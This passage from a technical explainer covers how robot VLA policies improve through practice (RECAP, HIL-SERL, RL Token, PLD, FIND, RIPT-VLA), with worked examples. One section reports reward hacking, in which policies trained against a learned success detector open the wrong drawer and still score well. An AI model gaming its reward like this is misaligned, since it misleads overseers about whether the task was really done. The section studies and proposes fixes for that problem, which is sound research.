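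$V$ is the value function, $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, and $a_t$ is its action. In post-training, $N$ is 50, so the formula covers the next second. If the value is −200 now and −120 fifty steps later, the advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = +30, where the −50 accounts for the 50 steps taken. The robot got 80 steps closer to finishing in 50 steps. If the value fifty steps later is −190, the advantage is −50 − 190 + 200 = −40, because the robot got only 10 steps closer in 50 steps. If the robot hesitates for a second and gets no closer, the advantage is −50, although an operator watching it might see nothing to correct.

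The same formula can trace the failure at the espresso machine back to the grasp. Suppose the robot grips the portafilter straight 80 per cent of the time, and succeeds at the task after 95 per cent of straight grips and 45 per cent of tilted ones. Suppose also that the rest of the task takes 1,000 steps either way and the penalty for failure is 10,000. The value is then −1,000 − 500 = −1,500 after a straight grip and −1,000 − 5,500 = −6,500 after a tilted one. Fifty steps earlier, before the robot closes its fingers, the value is the weighted average of the two minus 50, which is −2,550. The straight grip therefore has an advantage of +1,000 and the tilted one −4,000.

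The tilted grip scores −4,000 even in the 45 per cent of attempts where the robot goes on to fit the portafilter. When the robot fails, the attempt ends 8,500 steps worse than the value function predicted at the start. The grasp accounts for 4,000 of those steps and the later movements for the other 4,500. If developers instead scored every action by the attempt's final outcome, a tilted grip would count as good nearly half the time, and they would need many more attempts to learn that it was worse.

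This works only if the value function can recognise a tilted grip in the images and its training data include enough tilted grips that led to failure. O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026), in *DistAL*, argue that it often separates good situations from bad ones only by how far along the task they are, so an unstable grasp and a secure one can get the same value. The failure penalty helps, as in the example, but they consider the credit it assigns noisy and indirect. They replace the −1 per step with a penalty that grows as the camera images look less like the training data, on the assumption that unfamiliar scenes are bad ones. In simulation, this raised average success slightly, from 77.2 per cent with a RECAP-style reward to 78.4. The assumption fails when a good recovery takes the robot somewhere new, so they keep the large penalty for failed attempts.

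### Positive and negative labels

RECAP compares the advantage with a threshold to turn it into a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", which it adds to the policy's input just before the action. The policy then learns to reproduce the recorded action given the images, the instruction and the label, using the same kinds of loss as ordinary imitation learning. When the robot is working, the software always supplies the positive label. Roboticists call this method advantage conditioning.

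The developers set the threshold by deciding what share of the data to label positive. According to the appendix of the November preprint, Physical Intelligence labeled about 30 per cent of the demonstration data positive in pre-training and about 40 per cent of the robot's attempts in post-training. For T-shirts and shorts, where the policy already succeeded but worked slowly, the company labeled only about 10 per cent positive. An action with an advantage of +30 might therefore get a negative label.

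Take again the robot that lifts opaque mugs. After copying its operator, it lifts fast 52.5 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent of its fast lifts spill, while slow lifts never do. If every lift without a spill gets a positive label, that covers all the slow lifts and 60 per cent of the fast ones. Among the positive lifts, the share of fast ones is

$$\frac{0.525\times0.6}{0.525\times0.6+0.475}\approx0.40$$

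A policy trained on the labels and always given the positive one will therefore lift fast 40 per cent of the time, and its success rate rises from 79 to 84 per cent. After another round of attempts and training, the share of fast lifts falls to 28 per cent and success reaches 89 per cent. Training consists only of copying, but the policy improves because the labels mark which of its own actions to copy.

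This also explains how a robot can become faster than its operators. Every recording has quicker and slower stretches, and the positive label picks out the quicker ones. But the policy can learn slow lifts only because it already makes some. *Learning to Fold* (2026) likewise notes that such methods shift probability towards good actions the policy already produces. It describes an entry that won the online round of a laundry-folding competition with RECAP-style labels and a second technique that trains more often on good moments.

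Developers can also strengthen the effect of the label without more practice. RECAP leaves the label out 30 per cent of the time in training, so the network learns to act with and without it. The software can then exaggerate the difference between the two:

$$\hat\pi(a\mid o,\ell)\propto\pi(a\mid o,\ell)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid I,o,\ell)}{\pi(a\mid o,\ell)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here $I$ is the positive label and $\ell$ is the instruction. With $\beta=1$, the policy simply follows the label. In the mug example, $\beta=2$ immediately lowers the share of fast lifts to 28 per cent, the same share as after a second round of practice. Physical Intelligence found that high values of $\beta$ push movements to the edge of what the policy has learned and can make the robot too aggressive. The company therefore relies mainly on the threshold, and when it raises $\beta$ above 1, it keeps it between 1.5 and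 2.5.

### Why RECAP keeps the bad attempts

Physical Intelligence trains on both failed and successful attempts instead of deleting the failures, on the grounds that models generalise best from a lot of data, and uses the labels to stop the policy from repeating its mistakes. Keeping or deleting whole attempts would also be crude, because a robot that drops the portafilter at the last moment may have ground the coffee perfectly, and a successful attempt can contain a mistake. In one successful laundry episode, the robot's left arm swings up and crumples a shirt it has already folded, and the robot folds it again. The value function gives the swing a negative advantage, so the policy can learn from the recovery without learning the swing.

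There is some outside evidence that labelling attempts works better than deleting the failed ones. In simulated tests by O'Mahoney and Havoutis, the starting model had an average success rate of 75.1 per cent. Fine-tuning on successful attempts alone left the rate almost unchanged at 74.8 per cent, while RECAP-style labels raised it to 77.2. The effect of the labels varied widely, though. They raised success from 41.5 to 61.9 per cent when the camera was moved, but lowered it from 77.8 to 64.0 per cent when the layout was changed.

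### Why RECAP avoids policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods would use the advantage more directly, but they require the probability that the policy assigned to each action. Models like RT-2 output these probabilities. A flow-matching model doesn't, so computing the probability of a movement requires tracking how the flow stretches and squeezes probability as it turns noise into that movement. Physical Intelligence considers this too difficult to scale to large VLAs.

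Policy gradients also work best when the attempts come from the current policy, so the robot should make new attempts after every small update. Real robots can't do that quickly enough. RECAP instead trains for a long time on a fixed dataset that includes old demonstrations and attempts by earlier policies, an approach called offline reinforcement learning.

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) avoids both problems. It copies every recorded action but weights each one by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $\beta$ here sets how strongly the advantage counts. With $\beta=20$, the action with an advantage of +30 counts 33 times as much as the one with −40. Physical Intelligence objects that this comes close to discarding much of the data. With labels, both actions count fully, and the policy learns what each looks like.

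### The training cycle

RECAP trains a model in five steps:

1. Pre-train the value function, and then the VLA with labels, on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots.
2. Fine-tune the VLA on demonstrations of one task, with every example labeled positive.
3. Let the robot attempt the task while people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over when the robot makes a mistake.
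4. Fine-tune the value function on all the data for the task so far, work out new labels and fine-tune the policy with them.
5. Go back to step 3, if another round is worthwhile.

People produced the pre-training recordings, so at this stage the model learns from the results of their actions rather than its own. Some recordings end badly, including one in which the robot opens a fridge and tips over a water filter. During pre-training, RECAP compares the predicted value of each moment with the actual return from the rest of the attempt. This is noisier than looking one second ahead but needs only one prediction per example. Running the value function adds about 5 to 10 per cent to the training time.

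Step 2 is ordinary copying, meant to produce a policy good enough that its attempts are worth learning from. The training loop begins at step 3.

The takeovers work as in human-gated DAgger. RECAP labels every correction positive, regardless of the value function's estimate. This assumes that operators always correct well, though Physical Intelligence acknowledges that operators can't guarantee the best action and that interrupting a moving robot can be disruptive. It uses corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot actions it would not have found, and relies on unassisted attempts to refine the details. Other developers have adopted the same labeling rule. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), on humanoid robots for shops, uses it but looks 25 steps ahead instead of 50.

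In step 4, both networks start again from their pre-trained versions instead of continuing from the previous round, which Physical Intelligence found useful for preventing drift. Each round therefore repeats the fine-tuning on a larger collection of data. A round takes about 200 GPU-hours on average on Nvidia's H100 chips (the range is 20 to 520), or about a day on a server with eight of them. The finished robot doesn't need the value function, so it reacts as quickly as it would have without RECAP.

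### Laundry, boxes and espresso

Physical Intelligence tested the method on a robot with two arms, simple two-fingered grippers and three cameras. The team collected these attempts:

| Task | Time limit | Attempts for training |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts from a basket | 200 s | 300 unassisted per round, two rounds |
| Fold varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | 500 s | 450 unassisted, 287 with corrections |
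| Fold, label and stack a cardboard box | 600 s | 600 unassisted and 360 with corrections per round, two rounds |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 unassisted and 429 with corrections, one round |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up | 200 s | 600 per round, two rounds |

These are small amounts of data compared with what pre-training uses. If every attempt ran to the time limit, 300 attempts at folding a T-shirt would take about 17 hours of robot time, or a little over four hours on each of the team's four robots.

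People judged each attempt against criteria such as the quality of the fold or whether the box was damaged. The paper reports success rates and throughput, the number of successful attempts per hour. In the main comparison, the final model did better on every task than the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations alone. On varied laundry and espresso, throughput more than doubled and failures fell by about half. The final model's success rate was above 90 per cent on every task in that comparison except varied laundry.

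Most of the throughput gain on espresso must have come from speed. If failures halved and success ended above 90 per cent, the earlier model succeeded at least about 80 per cent of the time. The extra successes can then account for only about a one-eighth rise in throughput, so for throughput to double, the average attempt had to become more than 40 per cent shorter. Learning from its own attempts therefore made this robot faster, which is the improvement that more demonstrations are least able to provide.

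Folding T-shirts and shorts shows the effect of practice most clearly, because the team used no corrections there. The first round raised success above 90 per cent, the second mainly made the robot faster, and throughput rose by 50 per cent over both rounds. With boxes, throughput fell after the first round and then doubled in the second. Most of the remaining failures were attempts that ran out of time.

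In the test with the collar, the team laid out the shirt in a way that often made the policy trained on demonstrations fold it wrongly. After two rounds, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Physical Intelligence presents this as learning entirely from unassisted attempts, but for this experiment the appendix of its preprint lists about 1,000 unassisted attempts and 658 with corrections. The result shows that RECAP can remove one specific fault with fairly little data, but it is unclear how much of the improvement the robot achieved without human help.

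### Comparisons on the same data

Physical Intelligence also trained policies to fold T-shirts and shorts with AWR and with a version of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, using the same data as for its final model. Neither did much better than fine-tuning on demonstrations. With AWR, the robot had a reasonable success rate but was slow, which fits the idea that AWR resembles filtered copying. PPO needed an approximation to the missing action probabilities and very small updates to remain stable.

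The team points out that AWR and PPO had a slight advantage because they trained on attempts by policies that RECAP had already improved. They also had a disadvantage, because both started from π0.6, which had learned only by copying, while RECAP started from a model that had already learned from labels in pre-training. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the labels in post-training from the effect of the different starting model. It also covers only one task, and the PPO variant ran outside its usual conditions, with no fresh attempts between updates.

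For the RSS paper, the team added a test in which it trained the model only on demonstrations and corrections, without the robot's unassisted attempts. The robot folded T-shirts and shorts worse than when the model was trained on all three kinds of data. The test addresses the claim that copying people is enough, because demonstrations and corrections both consist of people's actions. But the team had said that practice on this task included no corrections, so the reduced model may have trained on little more than demonstrations. Physical Intelligence says that the value of corrections relative to unassisted attempts varies by task and that using both generally works best.

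### Tests by other teams

Other researchers have had more mixed results, though none tested the complete method. *RePO-VLA* (2026) reports that official code and trained models for RECAP weren't available, so its team used an open-source reproduction. Outside tests also tend to start from VLAs pre-trained without labels.

*SimPT* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on seven simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. A policy fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task succeeded 67.3 per cent of the time. RECAP raised this to 76.5 per cent, but HG-DAgger, which just copies corrections, reached 82.1 per cent. The corrections were unusually good because they came from a planning program that could return the simulator to an earlier moment in a failed attempt and finish the task from there, which worked for 98.9 per cent of failures. The comparison measured success but not speed,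 where RECAP had made its largest gains. Copying corrections may well be the better choice when good ones are easy to get.

Wang and colleagues also found a weakness in how RECAP produces its labels. The value function scores the same recordings it was trained on, so with little data it can memorise how each one ends. In one recording of a robot picking up a can, the predicted value rose before the gripper had closed. The team split the recordings into five groups, scored each group with a value function trained on the other four, and then smoothed out rapid fluctuations. In simulation, this raised the success rate from 76.5 to 79.4 per cent.

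On a real robot plugging in an Ethernet cable, the same change raised success from 18 of 25 scenarios to 24. The improved version solved every scenario the original solved and six more. If the two were equally good, all six differences would favour the new version only about one time in 64, so the improvement is probably real even though the test was small. Physical Intelligence's own value function trains on far more data, mixed with pictures and text from the web to prevent memorising, so smaller teams that adopt the method have more reason to worry about memorising.

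*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which trained policies on up to 96 robots, reports the least favourable result for RECAP. One round of RECAP raised average success over five tasks from 81.0 to 85.8 per cent, while the paper's own method, which copies successful attempts and concentrates on moments like those before a failure, reached 97.3. On the task of packing a phone and its accessories into a box, RECAP scored 75.0 per cent, down from 79.2 per cent for the policy it started from. Each of these two scores comes from 120 trials, so the drop is five more failures and could easily be chance.

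The amount of data explains at least part of the gap on the phone task. RECAP trained on 458 new attempts of two to three minutes each, or between 15 and 23 hours in total, along with recordings from earlier training. The rival method used about 660 robot-hours. RECAP was also tested in a reduced version, with a small value function for each task and no labels in pre-training. The result is therefore weak evidence of which method is better with equal data, but it shows that adding a value function and labels to a VLA doesn't guarantee a large improvement.

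### What RECAP leaves to people

People still do much of the work in each round. They judge every attempt, put the shirt back in the basket or the flattened box back on the table, and take over when the robot goes wrong. One round of the box task has 960 attempts to judge and reset. The value function automates only the step of turning the judgment of an attempt into a label for each action.

The method is also weak at exploration, meaning trying new ways of doing a task. It relies on randomness in the policy and on what operators show it. If every recording shows the portafilter held in one hand, practice will improve the robot's one-handed grip but is unlikely to teach it to use two. Physical Intelligence lists this weakness among the limitations, along with several settings, such as the threshold, that worked well but have not been tested systematically.

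The robot learns in batches. It makes several hundred attempts with fixed weights, and then the team retrains the model. If a new brand of cardboard tears easily on the third attempt, the robot will keep tearing it until the end of the round. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence published a faster method that updates a policy while the robot practises.

The company collected the attempts for each task where the robot was going to work, and tested the result in the same place. That is a sensible way to prepare a robot for a particular factory, but it doesn't show how well the policy would work with another espresso machine or another supplier's boxes. The company also ran the robot for long stretches without interruption, including 13 hours of making espresso and more than two hours of folding unfamiliar clothes in a home new to the robot. The home session comes closest to testing how well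 the policy works in a new place, but the paper reports only the session's length, not a success rate.

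## Making practice cheaper and less supervised

RECAP relies on people to judge and reset hundreds of attempts in each round, and few laboratories have the resources for many such rounds. Practice takes robot time, and someone or something must also judge every attempt, decide what to practise next, and reset the scene. Researchers have mostly tried to reduce one or two of these demands at a time. Their methods are forms of post-training, and most start from a model that has already learned the task by imitation.

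### Robot time

Practice used to take hundreds of hours. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), seven arms made over 580,000 grasp attempts in roughly 800 robot-hours to train QT-Opt, a Google system that learned to pick up objects. HIL-SERL, a system from Berkeley, cut this to a few hours per task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure:

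1. A person steers the robot for about five minutes to collect images of success and failure. The team trains a classifier, a small network, to tell them apart.
2. The person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises and receives a reward when the classifier detects success. Software updates the policy all the while, taking half of each training batch from human data and half from practice.
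4. When the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble, the person takes over briefly. These takeovers become rarer as the policy improves.
5. After each attempt, a scripted motion or the person resets the scene.

The robot then succeeded in all 100 trials on each of twelve tasks, including inserting a memory card and fitting a car dashboard. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt task took six. Policies that copied a similar amount of human data had an average success rate of 49.7 per cent and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4. A perfect score in 100 trials is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent.

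The system needed the corrections for the harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, it inserted the memory card in 48 per cent of trials and never fitted the dashboard, though it learned to flip an object in a pan in every trial.

A robot that tries out random movements could also bend a pin or crack a circuit board. For most tasks that involve contact, HIL-SERL limits the force in the arm's low-level controller, which works like a spring pulling the gripper towards a target. The controller keeps the target within a set distance of the gripper. If the spring's stiffness were 1,000 newtons per metre and the limit 1 centimetre, the steady push could not exceed 10 newtons, whatever the policy commanded. Luo and colleagues report that training did not damage the delicate parts, and the computer booted after the robot had assembled its motherboard.

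HIL-SERL trains a small policy for each task, with no VLA behind it. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, combine fast practice with Physical Intelligence's π0.6. Updating billions of parameters during practice would be too slow, so they keep the VLA fixed and train a small add-on:

1. Operators record 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations of the task. The team fine-tunes the VLA on them and trains an extra module to compress the VLA's internal state into one short vector, the RL token. A decoder learns to rebuild the original state from the vector, which forces the vector to keep the important information.
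2. The VLA, now fixed, makes some attempts to provide the first data.
3. The robot practises. The VLA proposes a chunk of movements, and the add-on outputs its own version of the next ten commands, a fifth of a second's worth.
4. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and can take over at any point.
5. Meanwhile, a value function learns to predict the outcome from the token and a chunk of movements, and the add-on learns to output chunks that the value function rates more highly.

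The add-on minimises

$$-Q(x,a)+\beta\,\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the situation, $a$ the add-on's chunk, $\tilde a$ the VLA's proposal, $Q$ the predicted outcome and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for departing from the proposal. Suppose that moving the connector to the left raises $Q$ by $g$ for each unit of distance. The loss is then smallest at a departure of $g/2\beta$. The robot therefore strays from the VLA's proposal only as far as the expected gain justifies. When Xu and colleagues removed the penalty, performance fell more than after any other change. When they hid the proposal from the add-on, it eventually did as well on an Ethernet cable but failed much more often on the way there, which matters if failures wear out the equipment.

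Practice covers only the hardest 5 to 20 seconds of a task, such as inserting a connector into its port. During training, a person decides when to switch from the VLA to the add-on. Grouping commands into chunks also makes credit assignment easier, because 20 seconds contain 1,000 commands but only 100 chunks.

The tasks were driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable. Each required between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data. On the screw task, success rose from 20 to 65 per cent. The VLA was already reliable with the Ethernet cable, so training improved its speed. Half of the trained policy's insertions were faster than any of the teleoperators' demonstrations. When the connector caught, the robot pressed and wiggled it, which no demonstration had shown.

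The figures for robot data leave out resets and other overhead. On the Ethernet task, five minutes of data took about 40 minutes to collect. *Physical AI* recommends counting resets and supervision as part of the effort that practice requires. By that measure, this method takes several times more effort than the data figures suggest.

Xu and colleagues also tried HIL-SERL on the Ethernet task, but it failed to learn. They attribute this to their robot running at 50 commands a second, compared with 10 in the original system, and to the lack of a box limiting where the gripper could go. The test shows that HIL-SERL is sensitive to its set-up, but it doesn't contradict the earlier results.

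### Putting the gains back into the large model

An add-on for each task leaves the VLA itself no better. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, train the VLA on what its add-ons have learned, a step known as distillation. Their method, PLD, works as follows:

1. The VLA attempts each task with fixed weights, and the team keeps the successful attempts as starting data.
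2. A small network learns by reinforcement to output a correction, which the software adds to the VLA's movement. The software caps the size of the correction so that practice stays near what the VLA already does.
3. The VLA begins a new set of attempts. After a random number of steps, the corrections switch on and the robot finishes the task. The team keeps the successes.
4. The team fine-tunes the VLA on these recordings by ordinary copying, after which it no longer needs the small network.

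Step 3 matters because a trained specialist rarely gets into the positions where the VLA goes wrong, so recordings of the specialist alone would contain few recoveries. Starting with the VLA produces recoveries, much as a human takeover does, but nobody has to watch.

On a real arm, Xiao and colleagues first fine-tuned π0 on 200 teleoperated recordings. The small networks then reached 100 per cent success on picking up a cube and inserting a peg within two hours, with no human takeovers. After distillation, the VLA picked up the cube in 30 of 30 trials, against 10 of 30 for a VLA fine-tuned on human demonstrations. Both inserted the peg every time. The VLA fine-tuned on demonstrations often pushed the cube into a corner, where the gripper got stuck, and no demonstration had shown a cube there. The gap appears on only one task, but it is too large to be chance and supports the argument that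 a policy needs data about its own mistakes. In simulation, PLD raised π0's average success rate on three sets of LIBERO tasks from 93.4 to 97.2 per cent.

People still collected examples of success and failure to train a classifier for each task, and during peg insertion they moved the hole between attempts to vary its position.

### Judging success

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, avoid both the person marking attempts and the separate classifier. A recording of a completed task shows how many steps were left at every moment, which gives a model something to predict at no extra cost. The method, which the team developed at Google DeepMind, has these steps:

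1. Fine-tune a vision-language model on demonstrations to do two things: output the operator's action and predict the number of steps left until the goal.
2. Keep one frozen copy as the judge and use another as the policy.
3. Let the robots attempt randomly chosen instructions. An attempt ends when the judge predicts almost no steps left, when time runs out, or when a person stops it.
4. Reward each action by how far the judge's prediction fell.
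5. Make highly rewarded actions more probable, discard the data and return to step 3.

The reward is

$$r_t=d(o_t,g)-d(o_{t+1},g)$$

where $d(o_t,g)$ is the predicted number of steps from observation $o_t$ to goal $g$. A push that takes the prediction from 40 to 37 earns 3. A push that sends the block spinning away and raises the prediction to 46 earns −6. The prediction does the same job as RECAP's value function with the sign reversed, and apart from the penalty for failure, this reward is RECAP's one-step advantage plus one.

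The plain sum of these rewards depends only on the first and last predictions, so a slow success would score as high as a quick one. The team therefore discounts each reward by 10 per cent for every step of delay, which favours fast progress.

They tested the method on robot arms that push coloured blocks around a table, following instructions such as moving a blue cube to a green star. One person watched three or four robots for about 20 hours, putting back fallen blocks and rearranging the table every few minutes, but did not judge their attempts. The success rate rose from about 62 per cent to about 87. The team then replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which was not in the training data. In about eight hours on two robots, the success rate rose from 63 to 85 per cent. The policy learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips, where it is less likely to spin.

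When a robot pushes objects around a table, small errors matter little and the camera shows nearly everything relevant. But in a simulated peg insertion task, the cameras could not show whether the peg was fully inserted, so Ghasemipour and colleagues had to add a reward bonus from the simulator. They also found that success could peak and then fall with further practice, and suspected that the policy was over-optimising the reward.

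### Satisfying the detector without doing the task

Practice makes a policy better at whatever earns the reward, which may not be the task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, a different team from the one behind HIL-SERL, documented this with a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. They trained policies in simulation using Robometer, a published model that estimates from eight video frames whether a robot has succeeded. They then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row below:

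| Reward used in practice | Opened the right drawer (%) | Opened the wrong drawer instead (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| The simulator's own record of success | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer on corrected images | 18.3 | 10.8 |

Practice with Robometer nearly tripled the number of wrong drawers. The 14-point gap between Robometer and the simulator's record is highly uncertain and could be as small as 4 points, but the simulated tests showed the same pattern over many more attempts.

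A developer could easily miss the problem, because the success rate also rose and Robometer looked accurate. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. But when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it scored the success higher only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

The cause is that most failures achieve very little and score low, while opening the wrong drawer looks like progress. In theory, a policy that training holds close to its starting behaviour changes the share of each outcome $k$ according to

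$$p'(k)\propto p(k)\,e^{s_k/\tau}$$

where $p(k)$ is the share before training, $s_k$ the outcome's score and $\tau$ a measure of how tightly training holds the policy. Suppose 15 per cent of attempts open the right drawer and score 0.8, another 15 per cent open the wrong one and score 0.7, and the rest do nothing useful and score 0.1. With $\tau=0.5$, the right drawer's share rises to 34 per cent and the wrong drawer's to 28, even though the detector prefers the right one. Both gain at the expense of the attempts that did nothing.

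Before practice starts, developers can use the same calculation to check whether any kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace. Luo and colleagues used this check to predict which of three arrangements of cubes Robometer would get wrong in a stacking task. Practice raised the share of wrong stacks from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement, but did not raise it in the other two.

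They fix this by redrawing each video with every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its starting place, then scoring the attempt again. The robot then gets no credit for opening the wrong drawer. This is easy in a simulator, which stores the position of every object, but a robot practising in a kitchen would need some other way to make such images.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robots' work, notes that researchers have hardly studied how far a policy can exploit a learned detector. It proposes scoring attempts again with several detectors not used in training. This would catch a policy that had learned the quirks of one detector, but it might have missed the wrong-drawer mistake, because practice with a second detector, RoboReward, led to the same mistake.

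### Choosing what to practise

A robot with several tasks to learn wastes time if it keeps repeating the ones it can already do. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, hand the choice to a general-purpose model that looks at the workspace. Their system, FIND, uses eight tasks in four pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging a mug on a stand and taking it off. It starts from π0.5, which the team fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations of each task, and then repeats this cycle:

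1. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra looks at a picture of the workspace and identifies which of the eight tasks are possible.
2. The software picks one of them at random, favouring those with the lowest recent success.
3. The robot attempts it. As in PLD, the VLA stays fixed and a small network proposes corrections, but the software applies a correction only if a value function predicts that it will help.
4. GPT-5.6 Terra compares pictures from before and after the attempt and decides whether it succeeded. The verdict serves as the reward and updates the task's success rate.
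5. The next cycle starts from whatever state the objects are in.

The probability of choosing task $i$ is

$$P(i)=\frac{\max(\epsilon,\,1-\hat p_i)}{\sum_{j\in F}\max(\epsilon,\,1-\hat p_j)}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the success rate over the last 20 attempts, $F$ is the set of tasks possible in the current scene, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps mastered tasks in occasional use. Suppose the robot could take a cube out of a bowl (recent success 90 per cent), open the drawer (80 per cent) or hang up the mug (30 per cent). It would choose them 10, 20 and 70 per cent of the time.

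Success on the eight tasks, as judged by people, rose from 55 to 71.9 per cent on average over five runs. In a representative six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and a person had to intervene 30 times, mostly after a dropped object had landed awkwardly. The robot needed help every 12 minutes on average, and its longest stretch without help was 48 minutes, so one person could probably look after several robots but could not leave them overnight.

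The policy seems unlikely to have learned to fool the judge, GPT-5.6 Terra. In a separate test, the judge agreed with people on all 100 pairs of pictures. At the end of training, it rated 70.4 per cent of attempts successful, slightly below the human figure. If the policy had been fooling it, its figure should have been clearly higher than the human one. Comparing two pictures also helps when the final scene alone is misleading, such as when a drawer was already open.

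The system does less than its name suggests. People wrote the list of tasks and the rules for when each is possible, and Fang and colleagues assume that the VLA can already do every task some of the time. The robot identifies which of these tasks it does badly, but it can't discover new ones.

### Resetting the scene

Fang and colleagues point out that a robot able to return the objects in any scene to their starting positions would already have much of the skill it was supposed to learn. FIND therefore pairs its tasks, so that taking the cube out of the bowl sets up the next attempt at putting it in. According to *Physical AI*, RoboCat, an earlier multi-task system, similarly learned to remove gears after inserting them. Xiao and colleagues had a two-armed robot insert a graphics card into a motherboard, move it to another slot, and return it to the table. After up to eight hours of training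 for each of the four stages, the robot repeated the cycle for at least an hour without help, recovering from its own failed steps.

A reverse task can also supply training data. Pulling a peg out of a hole is much easier than putting it in, and a recording of the removal played backwards shows roughly how to insert it. Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse to Advance*, use this idea with small policies instead of a VLA:

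1. A person demonstrates the easy task. The software reverses the recordings in time, and the team trains one policy for each direction.
2. The robot attempts the hard task, and the easy policy then returns the objects to a starting position. The two alternate.
3. If a reset fails, the arm goes back to its home position and waits for an operator to restore the scene.
4. A value function learns from all the attempts at the hard task, including the failures.
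5. The software reverses the successful runs of the easy task and removes pauses and any stretches that the value function rates as unhelpful. The hard policy retrains on what is left, and the cycle starts again.

Qiao and colleagues found that this beat other methods that use reversed recordings or reinforcement learning, both in simulation and on real robots. However, a reversed recording shows the gripper's path but not the forces the hard task requires, since pushing a peg into a tight hole takes different forces from pulling it out. The robot can learn those forces only from its own attempts at the hard task.

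Other systems have a vision-language model direct the resets. In *RoboClaw* (2026), the model decides when the robot has finished a step and then starts a separately trained policy that undoes it. The planner in *RADAR* (2026) writes each task and its exact reverse at the same time. If the robot completes the task but fails to undo it, the system keeps the recording and plans a new task from the current scene. Both systems use these resets mainly to collect recordings, so they save human effort even when the policy learns only by imitation.

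These methods don't work when a task uses something up or can't be undone. A robot can unplug a cable and plug it in again all night, but someone has to refill the coffee grinder and replace torn cardboard boxes. Practice without people is therefore most advanced for insertion, stacking and tidying, where the objects can be reused and the task is easy to undo.

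## Practising in simulation

A physics simulator is a program that computes how objects move and draws what a camera would see. Practising in one removes much of the human work needed to practise on a real robot. The software resets a scene by loading saved positions, even after the robot has dropped a glass. It stores the position of every object, so a simple rule is enough to score an attempt, for example by checking that a drawer is open by less than a centimetre. A graphics processor can also run many copies of a scene at once. The newsletter article *Fifty Failures a Day* repeats a remark by Jim Fan of Nvidia that developers train ten thousand robots in parallel and the real world is just one more environment.

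The VLA runs its usual control loop on images from the simulator. Simulated practice is a form of post-training, because the methods below all start from a VLA already trained by imitation. New attempts are quick to collect, so developers can gather a new batch after every update. This makes policy-gradient methods practical. Physical Intelligence avoided these methods on real robots partly because new attempts were too slow to collect.

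### RIPT-VLA step by step

The method of Tan and colleagues, RIPT-VLA, learns only from success and failure:

1. Fine-tune a pre-trained VLA on demonstrations of the tasks.
2. Pick a starting scene and an instruction, normally taken from the beginning of a demonstration.
3. Let a frozen copy of the VLA attempt the task 8 or 16 times from that scene. The copy draws its movements at random from its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
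4. Work out each attempt's advantage over the others in its group, discard groups in which every attempt had the same result, and repeat from step 2 until the batch is full.
5. Change the VLA's weights to make the movements in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. Then update the frozen copy and return to step 2.

The update in step 5 is PPO. The loss for one attempt is

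$$-\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $r$ is the probability of the attempt's movements under the new weights divided by their probability under the frozen copy. The clip function holds $r$ between the two limits. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a success stops influencing the weights once its movements are 20 per cent more probable than before, and a failure stops once they are 20 per cent less probable. One lucky attempt therefore can't change the policy much.

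The method assigns the same advantage to every movement in an attempt, so it needs many attempts to identify a bad grasp. Tan and colleagues don't use a value function because a good one would need to be about as large as the VLA.

The VLA must sometimes succeed before practice can begin. If it succeeds in 3.5 per cent of attempts, about 43 per cent of 16-attempt groups contain at least one success, and the software discards the rest. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, fewer than one group in 60 is usable.

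Tan and colleagues' most striking result was a rise in success from 3.5 to 97.2 per cent with one demonstration, but the model had already trained on 50 demonstrations of the same goal in a different scene, so it needed to transfer a skill rather than learn a new one. Practice was less effective when the scene stayed the same and the goal changed, for example from putting a mug on the right-hand plate to putting it on the left-hand one. With three demonstrations of the new goal, practice raised average success from 0.7 to 59.7 per cent, and with ten it raised it from 29.4 to 79.7 per cent.

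Each round in the single-task tests used 160 attempts, not counting the discarded groups. Fifteen rounds therefore take at least 2,400 attempts, or 20 hours on a real arm if each attempt lasts half a minute. Somebody would also have to restore the same scene 16 times in a row. The scene needn't be exactly the same, though, because the results barely changed when Tan and colleagues shifted the objects' starting positions at random, with a standard deviation of 2.5 centimetres. Adding more starting scenes improved the results and needs no demonstrations.

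Tan and colleagues ran all of these tests in simulation. They did not try the trained policies on a real robot.

### Copying the scene mid-attempt

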